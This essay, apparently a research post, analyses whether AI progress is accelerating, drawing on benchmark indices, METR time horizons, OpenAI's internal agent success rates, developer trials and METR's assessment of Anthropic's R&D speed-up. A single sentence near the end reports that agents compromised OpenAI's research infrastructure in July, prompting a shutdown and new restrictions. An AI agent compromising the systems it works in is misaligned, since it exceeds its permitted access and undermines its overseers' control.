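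The same data also help explain why the first estimate put the bend in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. At o1-mini's release, the line for reasoning models is already about 4.7 points above the line for other models. Epoch AI's first method didn't allow jumps, so it could reach the higher level only by starting the faster line earlier. If we extend the two newer lines backward, they meet in early February 2024. A jump in September followed by faster progress could therefore look like a gradual bend in the spring.

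It takes several models to show that the speed has changed again. Todd makes this point about Claude Mythos Preview, which seemed well ahead of trend on Anthropic's index but roughly on trend when outsiders converted its score to Epoch AI's. If a fourteenth record-setting model appeared 6 points above the trend line, about five months ahead of schedule, it would raise the fitted slope only from 14 to about 15 points a year, assuming the models were evenly spaced. That model could be the start of a faster trend or just unusually good, and we would learn more from the next two or three releases than from any analysis of it.

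Epoch AI forecasts that, if the current trend continues, a record-setting model released on 1 January 2027 will score 170 points, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176. A score above 176 would be a good reason to suspect that progress had sped up again, although new benchmarks could shift the scale slightly before then.

The faster period may instead be the steep part of an S-curve. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits METR's time horizons with two S-curves, one for the underlying models and one for reasoning. In this account, the underlying models improved fastest just after the first reasoning model appeared, and reasoning would soon pass its own fastest point. Progress would then level off unless another breakthrough of similar size followed.

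That paper, from February 2026, tests its curves only on the data used to fit them. Its forecast also stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so nobody could have chosen between the two from the scores available at the time.

### How quickly an acceleration would show up

Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months in simulated scores, but this depended on the quality of the data. They simulated a series of models whose abilities improved at a steady rate, then two, four or eight times as fast. They tested each model on a random quarter of 30 artificial benchmarks and estimated the models' abilities from the scores alone. Then they fitted a line with one breakpoint to the estimated abilities of the best models, and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the breakpoint was at least a set multiple of the slope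 before it.

Detection was this quick when the scores had moderate errors and every model accelerated. It took longer when only a quarter of the models did. Errors mattered most, and raising them from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

The trade-off for such quick detection is a false-alarm rate that averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the size of the errors and the length of the record. If speed doubles in 10 of 100 periods and the method detects all ten, it will also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms will be real.

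On real scores, the method found a bend in April 2024 with a ratio of 1.95. Ho and colleagues had set the threshold at 2, so the bend narrowly failed to count. When they added the sparse data from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7. A fixed threshold is useful because it keeps people from lowering it afterwards, but the difference between 1.95 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either slope.

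They also tried a forecast from the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models. It slightly underestimated the scores of the following year. They had deliberately chosen the worst possible moment for a straight-line forecast, so the result shows how such a forecast fails when the training method changes, but not how often that happens.

### How a moving baseline hides acceleration

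So far the baseline has been a fixed period in the past. Comparing each year with the one before may seem more natural, but it can hide an enormous change. Suppose progress gets 50% faster every year.

| Year | Points gained | Compared with the year before | Compared with year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | | 1 |
| 2 | 15 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 3 | 22.5 | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 4 | 33.8 | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
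| 5 | 50.6 | 1.5 times | 5.1 times |

If a company promised to take extra precautions once progress was five times as fast as normal, it would have to take them in year five under a fixed baseline. It would never have to under a baseline that moved forward every year, because progress would always be 1.5 times as fast as the baseline.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, insist on a fixed baseline for this reason. They want AI companies to share a rule for recognizing when AI has greatly sped up AI research. They propose a threshold of progress at least five times as fast as the baseline for at least three months. They measure a company's progress by how much its best score rises per year and compare this with the company's own earlier trend.

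They illustrate the rule with Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's index, the company's best score rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, or about 43.6 points a year. Their baseline was 16.4 points a year, the rate of increase from Claude 3 Opus in early 2024 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. The ratio of the two rates was 2.7, well below five.

But someone still has to choose which period sets the fixed baseline. Anterola and colleagues consider using either 2024 alone or 2018 to 2024, and note that 2024 would give a somewhat higher baseline if progress had already sped up. If Anthropic's models had improved only about half as fast before 2024, as the ECI suggests for the field as a whole, Mythos Preview's gain would be around five times the older baseline. The same model could then be far below the threshold or right at it, depending on which baseline is used. A company should therefore commit to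 a baseline before it knows which one would give the result it prefers.

### A forecast published in advance

Researchers who hold back old scores for an out-of-sample test have usually seen those scores already, and this can influence which curves they try. A forecast published before the results exist avoids this problem, but it must be clear enough to score. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* describes a prediction, made in January 2026, that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The forecaster later decided the prediction had failed, but on a second look found this more ambiguous.

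Numerical forecasts are easier to check. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025) predicted the best scores in January 2026 on three tests of AI agents. SWE-bench Verified uses real programming problems, Cybench uses tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, and RE-Bench uses machine learning research problems. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches human experts.

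Apollo Research first compared six forecasting methods on past results from 38 models. The method it chose extends a straight line through models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, then uses an S-curve to convert the predicted rating into a benchmark score. For the first two tests, it made one forecast for models with basic supporting software and another for models whose software and prompts developers had carefully tuned.

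Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best scores at the end of 2025 and the median predictions from a survey of 421 people.

| Test | Apollo Research, basic software | Apollo Research, tuned software | Survey median | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.1 | 1.13 |

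Progress was faster than Apollo Research predicted on Cybench and RE-Bench, and slightly slower on SWE-bench Verified if we use the forecast for tuned software. Apollo expected RE-Bench scores to reach the human level around December 2026, about a year later than they did, though its 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

This is roughly what we would expect if the trend had bent upward in late 2024. Apollo Research had fitted its curves almost entirely to models from before the switch to reasoning, and warned that even its higher forecasts might be too low as a result. Scores on SWE-bench Verified had less room to rise above the forecast, because all the models Epoch AI had tested had together solved only 87% of its problems.

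The RE-Bench result is less impressive than it looks, because Apollo Research's forecast assumed little tuning and the actual score covers only five of the seven tasks. The clearest miss was on Cybench, where the survey did no better. Some respondents who explained their answers had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. They seem to have been wrong about both what companies would report and how fast the models would improve.

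## Whether benchmark gains carry over to open-ended work

The best evidence that AI progress has sped up comes from tests of programming and mathematics. People care about those tests mostly because they expect the gains to carry over to work like running a research project or building a product, where nobody has written down the goal and the scoring rule in advance. Whether the gains carry over depends partly on how well the tests represent that work.

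Construct validity is how well a test measures what people use it to measure. A driving test in an empty car park can be fair and repeatable, but a high score is weak evidence that someone can drive through a busy city. If driving schools start training pupils in the same car park, scores will rise faster than the pupils' driving improves.

### Why scores can rise faster than usefulness

Comparing dozens of models on hundreds of tasks usually requires a program to mark the answers, so researchers choose tasks with a clear endpoint. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones: they are scored automatically, none involve working with or competing against other agents, few require the model to be careful with a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. Lee adds that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, goals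 can change partway through, and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

Tasks that are easy to mark are also convenient for reinforcement learning, because a program can mark and reward millions of attempts. No program can do that for a task like "find out why customers are leaving", where it may take months to learn whether an answer was right. So even if companies ignored benchmarks, their models would probably improve fastest on the kind of task that benchmarks contain.

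Memorization can widen the difference between benchmark scores and performance on open-ended work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of SWE-bench, a test built from real programming problems. Given only the description of a bug, models could often name the file that contained it. They did this far more often for projects in SWE-bench than for other projects, probably because they had seen the SWE-bench projects in training.

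Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from METR's benchmark about whether AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. I think the evidence supports a weaker conclusion.

Kwa and colleagues rated METR's longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as a novel situation or a limited resource. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than 8, whereas writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15. Models did worse on the messier tasks than task length would predict, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner ones. Nobody can tell from these tasks whether the rate of improvement would also be similar on much messier work.

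### The same code, graded twice

Having people grade the same work again can show what automatic marking misses. In August 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from earlier that year, 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. The model's code passed the projects' automatic tests on 38% of the tasks. METR's staff then reviewed the code as a project's maintainers would, and judged that none of it was ready to use. Even working code had problems such as missing documentation, too few tests of its own or poor style.

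Neither number measures usefulness well, because the 38% doesn't reflect the work left to do and the 0% gives no credit for nearly finished code. METR estimated that the passing code needed another 20 to 30 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task.

The 0% is also a poor starting point for a trend because models can improve a lot before any of their code is ready to use. Recording how many minutes each repair takes would show that improvement much earlier.

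### Paid projects

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video production and game development. An agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human graders, rather than an automatic marking system, decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. In the first round, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

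GDPval, another 2025 test of professional work, gave a very different impression. OpenAI had experienced professionals write and grade 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, according to Margondai and colleagues. The graders, who didn't know which work came from a person, rated the best model's work as good as or better than the human expert's in just under half of the tasks.

A GDPval task is a single assignment, such as a document or a spreadsheet, with a fairly complete description. A Remote Labor Index project can require several kinds of file that have to fit together, and a client may reject the work over one corrupted video or a building that doesn't match its floor plan. Both are reasonable definitions of professional work, but in 2025 AI could do it about half the time on GDPval and almost never on the Remote Labor Index.

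Both results are more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since, so neither shows what AI can do today. The first Remote Labor Index score also comes from only six successful projects, too few to measure a trend from.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

More recent evidence comes from records of what AI companies' own staff ask agents to do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often agents completed research tasks on their own. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

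This is very fast progress on work that people wanted done, but success varied widely by type of task. The table combines figures from OpenAI with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Kind of task | Completed by agents on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
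| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Whether a task involves programming doesn't fully explain how well agents do it. The lowest rate in the table is for a programming task, writing code for the systems that run models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. OpenAI's researchers also told the company that agents still had trouble with research judgment and planning experiments.

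OpenAI's September 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, used an AI classifier to judge from records of the agents' work whether each task had succeeded. The report grouped tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed, and left out cases with an uncertain outcome. Leaving those cases out could change the success rate. For example, if 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 47 fail and 13 are uncertain, the success rate is 46% without the uncertain cases, but 40% if they were all failures.

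The September report also found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. An agent that needs a correction partway through a task can still be very useful, but it isn't doing the work alone. Success rates from different reports may not be comparable if only one counts tasks that people helped to finish.

OpenAI itself warned that part of the improvement might come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Suppose an agent succeeds on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of its tasks and the rest are coding, its overall success rate rises from 30% to 47%, even though it hasn't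 improved at either.

A shift toward harder tasks can also hide improvement. Suppose a better model raises success on easy tasks from 60% to 75% and on hard ones from 20% to 35%. Researchers start to trust it and give it more hard tasks, so the share of hard tasks rises from 20% to 60%. The overall success rate then falls from 52% to 51%, even though the new model is 15 percentage points better at both kinds.

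OpenAI found that its researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks as 2026 went on, which would tend to hide progress. Comparing tasks of similar length removes some of this effect, but two three-hour tasks can still differ a lot in difficulty. The best check would be to publish the monthly success rate for each kind of task, then recalculate the overall rate using the March mix of tasks.

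### Programmers with and without AI

Success rates also leave out the time people spend giving instructions and checking results. If a programmer asks an agent to do a task that would take the programmer three hours, the programmer still has to check the result and start again if it's wrong.

| Agent's success rate | Total time if checking takes 20 minutes | Total time if checking takes an hour |
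|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2 hours 39 minutes | 3 hours 19 minutes |
| 46% | 1 hour 57 minutes | 2 hours 37 minutes |

With quick checks, doubling the success rate triples the time saved, from 21 minutes to 63. With slow checks, only the better agent saves time, and the weaker one slows the programmer down. Usefulness can therefore lag behind a rising score for a while and then grow faster than the score.

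METR measured the overall effect of AI directly in an experiment from February to June 2025, with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. It randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task, then compared completion times. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The result was surprising because programming benchmark scores were rising very quickly at the time.

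In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Taken at face value, within about a year AI went from clearly slowing the returning developers down to probably speeding them up, but both new intervals include zero.

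METR thinks the second experiment probably understates the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

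Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI reduces the total time by 25%. If the developer holds back from the experiment four of the five tasks on which AI helps, the experiment covers six tasks and finds a reduction of only 8%. As AI gets better, people hold back more of these tasks, so an experiment like this could miss an acceleration in usefulness.

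But we can't infer the size of the benefit from the developers' reluctance. People can prefer a tool because it makes work more pleasant, and METR's first experiment showed that developers' estimates of their own speed could be unreliable. Some also did other work while their agents ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. METR believes AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but describes its data as only very weak evidence of how much more.

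Infobae reports that in an OpenAI survey, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the company's latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In another OpenAI survey, the median answer was that researchers would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep their coding agents for three months. These are strong preferences, and people who use a tool every day know things about it that a benchmark can't measure, but the choices were hypothetical and the researchers didn't have to give anything up.

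### From more code to more finished software

AI may speed up coding much more than it increases the amount of finished software. In a 2026 study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%.

A bottleneck could produce numbers like these. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, and AI speeds up only the 36 spent writing code, not the 64 spent deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and talking to customers.

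| Speed of writing code | Hours per release | Releases compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 100 | 1 |
| 2 times | 82 | 1.22 times |
| 2.8 times | 77 | 1.30 times |
| 4 times | 73 | 1.37 times |
| 8 times | 68.5 | 1.46 times |
| Instant | 64 | 1.56 times |

Increasing coding speed from twice the original to eight times adds only about 20% to the number of releases. Someone who measured only coding speed would see extremely fast progress even though the number of releases had nearly stopped growing. The limit of 1.56 lasts only until AI can also review and test the code. Then the other 64 hours start to shrink, and releases could speed up suddenly.

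Release counts are also an imperfect measure. A company might use the extra coding to improve each release instead of releasing more often, and some useful programs, such as a script someone writes for an afternoon's work, are never released.

AI research seems to have similar bottlenecks. The iXBT article reports that OpenAI's agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day in October, up from 0.5, which Infobae dates to May. Yet on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the company's frontier had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The second period of faster progress, if there was one, was nowhere near as dramatic as the elevenfold rise in agents' working time. (Most of the index period came before that rise, so the full effect may not have shown up yet.)

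OpenAI wrote in September that overall progress would probably not keep pace with measures such as the amount of code its researchers write, because the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more and more of their effort. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some parts of AI research, but that the whole process had not accelerated significantly.

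### Naam's argument about real tasks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's records to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. He claims that the tasks AI can complete in real research are much shorter than those it can complete on benchmarks, and that this gap is growing.

Naam puts 80% time horizons at about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. He calculates that benchmark-based estimates are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's, which implies benchmark horizons of roughly six and nine hours. The original AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of very rapid AI progress, was off by more than a hundredfold.

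We can check the OpenAI figure roughly from the success rates above. If we treat the two groups of tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale) and draw METR's type of success curve through them, we get these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

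The October figure for 80% success agrees with Naam's, although he used a different method and first raised OpenAI's numbers to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. His first claim therefore looks broadly right, but the exact number is sensitive to small changes in the success rate. If OpenAI's agents had succeeded on 34% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 20 minutes. At 36%, it would have been 13 minutes. The 50% horizon would have changed by only about three minutes.

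Using 80% also makes the gap look larger. At 50%, OpenAI's agents could handle research tasks of a little over two hours in October, while METR estimated roughly 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, about seven times as long. OpenAI's October models were probably more capable than that version, so the real gap at 50% is likely more than sevenfold, but it may still be well below 33-fold.

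There are several possible explanations for the gap that have little to do with weak models:

- **Ambiguous or impossible tasks.** Benchmark designers check that a task has a solution, while a busy researcher may ask for something unclear or impossible.
- **Expert times.** METR's times come from newcomers to a project, and Naam notes that an expert may be as much as ten times faster.
- **Choice of tasks.** Researchers may keep the easy jobs they can do in a few minutes and give agents the annoying ones, or do the opposite.

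Impossible tasks affect the 80% horizon far more than the 50% horizon. Suppose an agent has an 80% horizon of one hour and a 50% horizon of four hours on clear tasks. If 15% of the tasks people give it are impossible, it has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon falls to 15 minutes, while its 50% horizon falls only to 2.8 hours. If 20% are impossible, even a perfect agent would have almost no 80% horizon. Naam adjusts for impossible tasks, but his result depends heavily on how many he assumes.

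The use of experts' times could explain even more of the gap. When Kwa and colleagues tested models on METR's own code, the models did worse than expected from the regular maintainers' times, but about as well as expected from outside contractors' times. If OpenAI's estimates reflect how long its own researchers would take, a "two-hour" task could take a newcomer most of a week in the extreme case. A tenfold difference would reduce Naam's 33-fold gap to about threefold and could eliminate the gap at 50%.

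But this doesn't make the real-world figures wrong. A company deciding whether to give a job to an agent will usually compare the agent with its own experienced staff, and those staff do give it unclear instructions, so the shorter horizons are the better guide for that decision. METR's longer horizons are more useful for predicting how an agent would compare with a newly hired freelancer.

### A constant gap or a widening one

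Naam's second claim matters more for whether progress is accelerating. If real-work horizons stay a constant fraction of benchmark horizons, they follow the same trend with a delay. If that fraction keeps shrinking, they grow more slowly than benchmark horizons.

Suppose the benchmark horizon is now eight hours and doubles every four months, while the horizon for real work is 15 minutes, a 32-fold gap.

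| Months from now | Benchmark horizon | Real work, constant gap | Real work, doubling every eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 hours | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 8 | 32 hours | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| 16 | 128 hours | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| 24 | 512 hours | 16 hours | 2 hours |

With a constant gap, the time horizon on real work reaches eight hours after 20 months. Any acceleration on the benchmark appears in real work at the same time, because the two lines stay parallel on a logarithmic chart. With the slower doubling time, the real-work horizon takes 40 months to reach eight hours, and by then the benchmark horizon is 1,024 times as long.

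Even a large gap between performance on benchmarks and on real work is compatible with very fast progress. Naam's 33-fold difference is about five doublings. If that gap stayed constant, performance on real work would trail benchmark performance by about 22 months at METR's doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. At the long-run doubling time of 196 days, it would trail by about 32 months.

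Naam argues that the gap is widening because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. The rough calculation above supports him at 80%, where the horizon grew only 1.3-fold in seven months. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, which is between METR's long-run doubling time and its shorter one for models released since 2023.

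Naam uses a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index double the 80% horizon. At 14 to 16.4 points a year, the benchmark horizon should have grown about 3.1- to 3.8-fold over the same seven months, so the gap at 80% widened by a factor of about 2.4 to 2.9. If the 50% benchmark horizon grew at the same rate, the gap at 50% widened by only about 20% to 40%, which could easily come from errors in the estimates.

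The difference arises because OpenAI's success curve became flatter. In March, doubling a task's length halved the odds of success, but in October it reduced them by only about 37%. Agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones. We would expect this if some failures, such as those caused by unclear requests, have little to do with length, since better models can't remove them just by being able to work for longer. It could also mean that agents still make careless mistakes on simple tasks, which would limit how far people can trust them.

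June to October was also an unusual period at OpenAI. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with significant new restrictions that may have made some tasks harder for agents to complete. Google has published figures for only one period, which isn't enough to tell whether the gap is growing there.

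The records therefore give good evidence of a large gap and some evidence that it is widening for work that needs high reliability. For tasks that agents complete about half the time, the data fit a roughly constant gap. In the software data, activity has clearly grown more than releases, but two data points can't show whether that difference is still growing.

None of these records yet shows that AI progress on real work is accelerating. OpenAI's rates for March and October give only one speed of change, and detecting acceleration requires at least two. The monthly data OpenAI has begun to collect could eventually provide more, if the company keeps the same definitions of success and task length and reports how the mix of tasks changes.

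## One claim checked: Anthropic's models in 2026

METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast after October 2025 as before. METR based this estimate on benchmarks, not on the company's everyday work.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They name METR's assessment as the biggest single reason for the change.

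### The exact claim

METR made a measurement and a judgement that are easy to confuse. The measurement is that Anthropic's models' scores on the AECI, the company's own benchmark index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR also judged, partly from evidence it couldn't publish, that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had, on average, from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

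At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic would have made as much progress in a year as it made in about 23 months at the old pace. The equivalent would be about 16 months at 1.3 times the old rate and three years at 3 times.

METR compared Anthropic's recent rate of improvement with its average over the 19 months before October 2025. Several newspapers made a slightly different claim, that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as a year ago. If the company was already speeding up during those 19 months, its pace just before October was above the average, so it has less than doubled since then.

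The claim also covers only one company and one kind of task. It compares two periods, so it would still be true if the rate had jumped once and then stayed the same.

### What METR saw and what Anthropic removed

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they reviewed internal data on benchmarks, headcount, AI use and training compute (the amount of computation used to train a model), and held about fifteen interviews. Zvi quotes METR as saying that the interviews left out particularly sensitive topics and that Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases.

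METR then sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better the training methods have become) and details of bottlenecks that might slow the company.

So Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, selected the public evidence, but it isn't obvious which way this biases the result. Anthropic's stated reason for withholding some of it was that the information could help other developers go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes McCandlish's explanation that publishing "exactly what is driving the speedup" would give others a road map. If Anthropic selected on that basis, it would have removed the strongest evidence of a speed-up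 first, and the published evidence would be the weaker part of the case.

Anthropic could withhold METR's reasons, but METR kept the right to publish its highest-level conclusions and to disclose when they depended on missing evidence. The verdict was not unanimous. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, includes METR's statement that the team still had considerable disagreements and that "most" of those on the project had come to believe in the doubling. They had thought beforehand that a large acceleration would be surprising, so it is less likely that they were just confirming what they expected.

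METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but it did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also admits that it could lose access in the future if it criticizes redactions.

Anthropic's incentives are mixed. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress. But its safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of speed, which gives it a reason to report a lower number. In a public report in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was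 higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

Nobody can measure the speed of AI research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public wording made the company seem further from its threshold than it had reason to think it was. METR judged that the August document understated the acceleration overall. This is a good reason to prefer an outside estimate, even if most of the evidence for it is missing.

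### One step or a steeper line

The public can see only the models that Anthropic releases, and these leave room for a less dramatic story. Anthropic's own fit through its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rises by about 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview came out about 5.8 points above that line, which is about five months ahead of schedule. Claude Opus 4.7, which followed it, was only about 1 point above the line. Perhaps Anthropic made one unusually good model and otherwise carried on as before. (Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview and so didn't advance the frontier, which makes it weak evidence either way.)

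To see why a step and a faster rate are hard to tell apart, suppose a company's models had been gaining 1 point a month before October 2025. In the first column below, they keep gaining 1 point a month, plus an extra 6 points in the sixth month. In the second, they gain 1.5 points every month.

| Months after October 2025 | Points gained, one step | Points gained, faster rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
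| 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 12 | 9 |
| 9 | 15 | 13.5 |
| 12 | 18 | 18 |

Both companies gain 18 points in the year. A straight line fitted to the first column rises 1.6 points a month, compared with 1.5 for the second, even though the first company's normal pace never changed. So a steeper fitted line can't show that the pace rose.

Later models can show whether Mythos was a single step. In the first column, a line through the readings up to month nine rises by 1.8 points a month, and adding the twelfth month lowers this to 1.6. If Mythos was a single step, adding the models that came after it should eventually lower Anthropic's estimate in the same way.

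It went up instead. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document Anthropic published with that model, gave an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR says its own figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express gives the codenames of three of them and when their training ended: Model 2 (July), Model 3 (August to September) and Model 4 (September to October).

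The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with the margin of error. The best public evidence against the single step is that the new models stayed on the steeper line instead of falling back toward the old one. But there are only three new models, all finished within about four months of each other, and Anthropic could have made a second step soon after the first.

Unreleased models also need to be dated the same way as released ones. Suppose every model is released two months after its training ends. If we date the old models by release and the new ones by the end of training, fourteen months of progress will appear to take twelve, a 17% speed-up with no change in the real pace. This mismatch in dates couldn't produce a ratio of 1.9 by itself, because the delay would have to be almost eleven months, but it could inflate a smaller ratio.

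The number of attempts is less of a problem here than with the mathematics results, but a model allowed to use more computing power on each task will usually score higher. METR had data on how much agents spent on sample tasks, but outsiders can't check whether the newer models had larger budgets on the AECI, because most of its benchmarks are internal.

### How much a point is worth

The ratio of 1.9 accurately measures acceleration only if each AECI point represents the same gain in capability. Nobody has shown this for the ECI, and fewer people can examine the AECI. If the AECI overstates recent gains by about a third, as Lewis's recalculation suggested the ECI might, the ratio falls to about 1.4.

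Anthropic's benchmarks are also getting saturated, as METR notes, so the newest models' scores are less certain. The estimate of how fast recent progress was depends on those scores.

### Changing the comparison

When METR's researchers repeated the calculation with other reasonable choices of method, the estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9. The confidence interval doesn't reflect this variation, because it allows for errors in the data under a single method.

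All of the alternatives gave some acceleration, which is reassuring about the direction. But at a factor of 1.1, a year's progress would equal about thirteen months at the old rate, and hardly anyone would have noticed. The range alone doesn't show whether 1.1 came from one eccentric choice or several sensible ones, which greatly affects how seriously we should take it.

The most informative alternative includes models from all developers, which lowers the ratio from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. The figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may be too low, in which case 1.9 overstates how much the company has sped up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Then the other companies' scores overstate their models' abilities, and the combined trend is a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

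A third possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. A company that has fallen behind can improve quickly by adopting methods its rivals have already shown to work, even if the field as a whole isn't moving much faster. Here is how that might look, with made-up scores.

| October of | Best model from other companies | Anthropic's best model | Best of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 140 | 137 | 140 |
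| 2025 | 155 | 150 | 155 |
| 2026 | 170 | 176 | 176 |

Anthropic gains 13 points in the first year and 26 in the second, so its pace doubles. The record gains 15 and then 21, so its pace rises by a factor of 1.4. Five of Anthropic's 26 points only bring it to the level its rivals had already reached.

Some evidence supports this. When OpenAI's o3 came out in April 2025, it was 8.5 AECI points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's best public model at the time. The baseline therefore includes a period when Anthropic was well behind.

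But catching up no longer explains a company's progress once it is in front. Claude Fable 5 set the record on Epoch AI's public index in June 2026, and Anthropic finished training the three unreleased models after that. If those models continued the steeper line, as Zvi describes, Anthropic was improving quickly without a public leader to copy. I think catching up probably explains some of the difference between 1.4 and 1.9, but not the whole acceleration.

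METR says its estimate may be too high for several reasons, including an unusually slow start from 2023 to 2025. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20% faster than the baseline, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. The normal pace would have to be 90% faster than the baseline to eliminate the acceleration.

However, the baseline isn't slow for the field as a whole, because it starts in March 2024, a month before the rate of progress nearly doubled according to Epoch AI's first analysis. If METR's doubling is right, it comes on top of that earlier increase.

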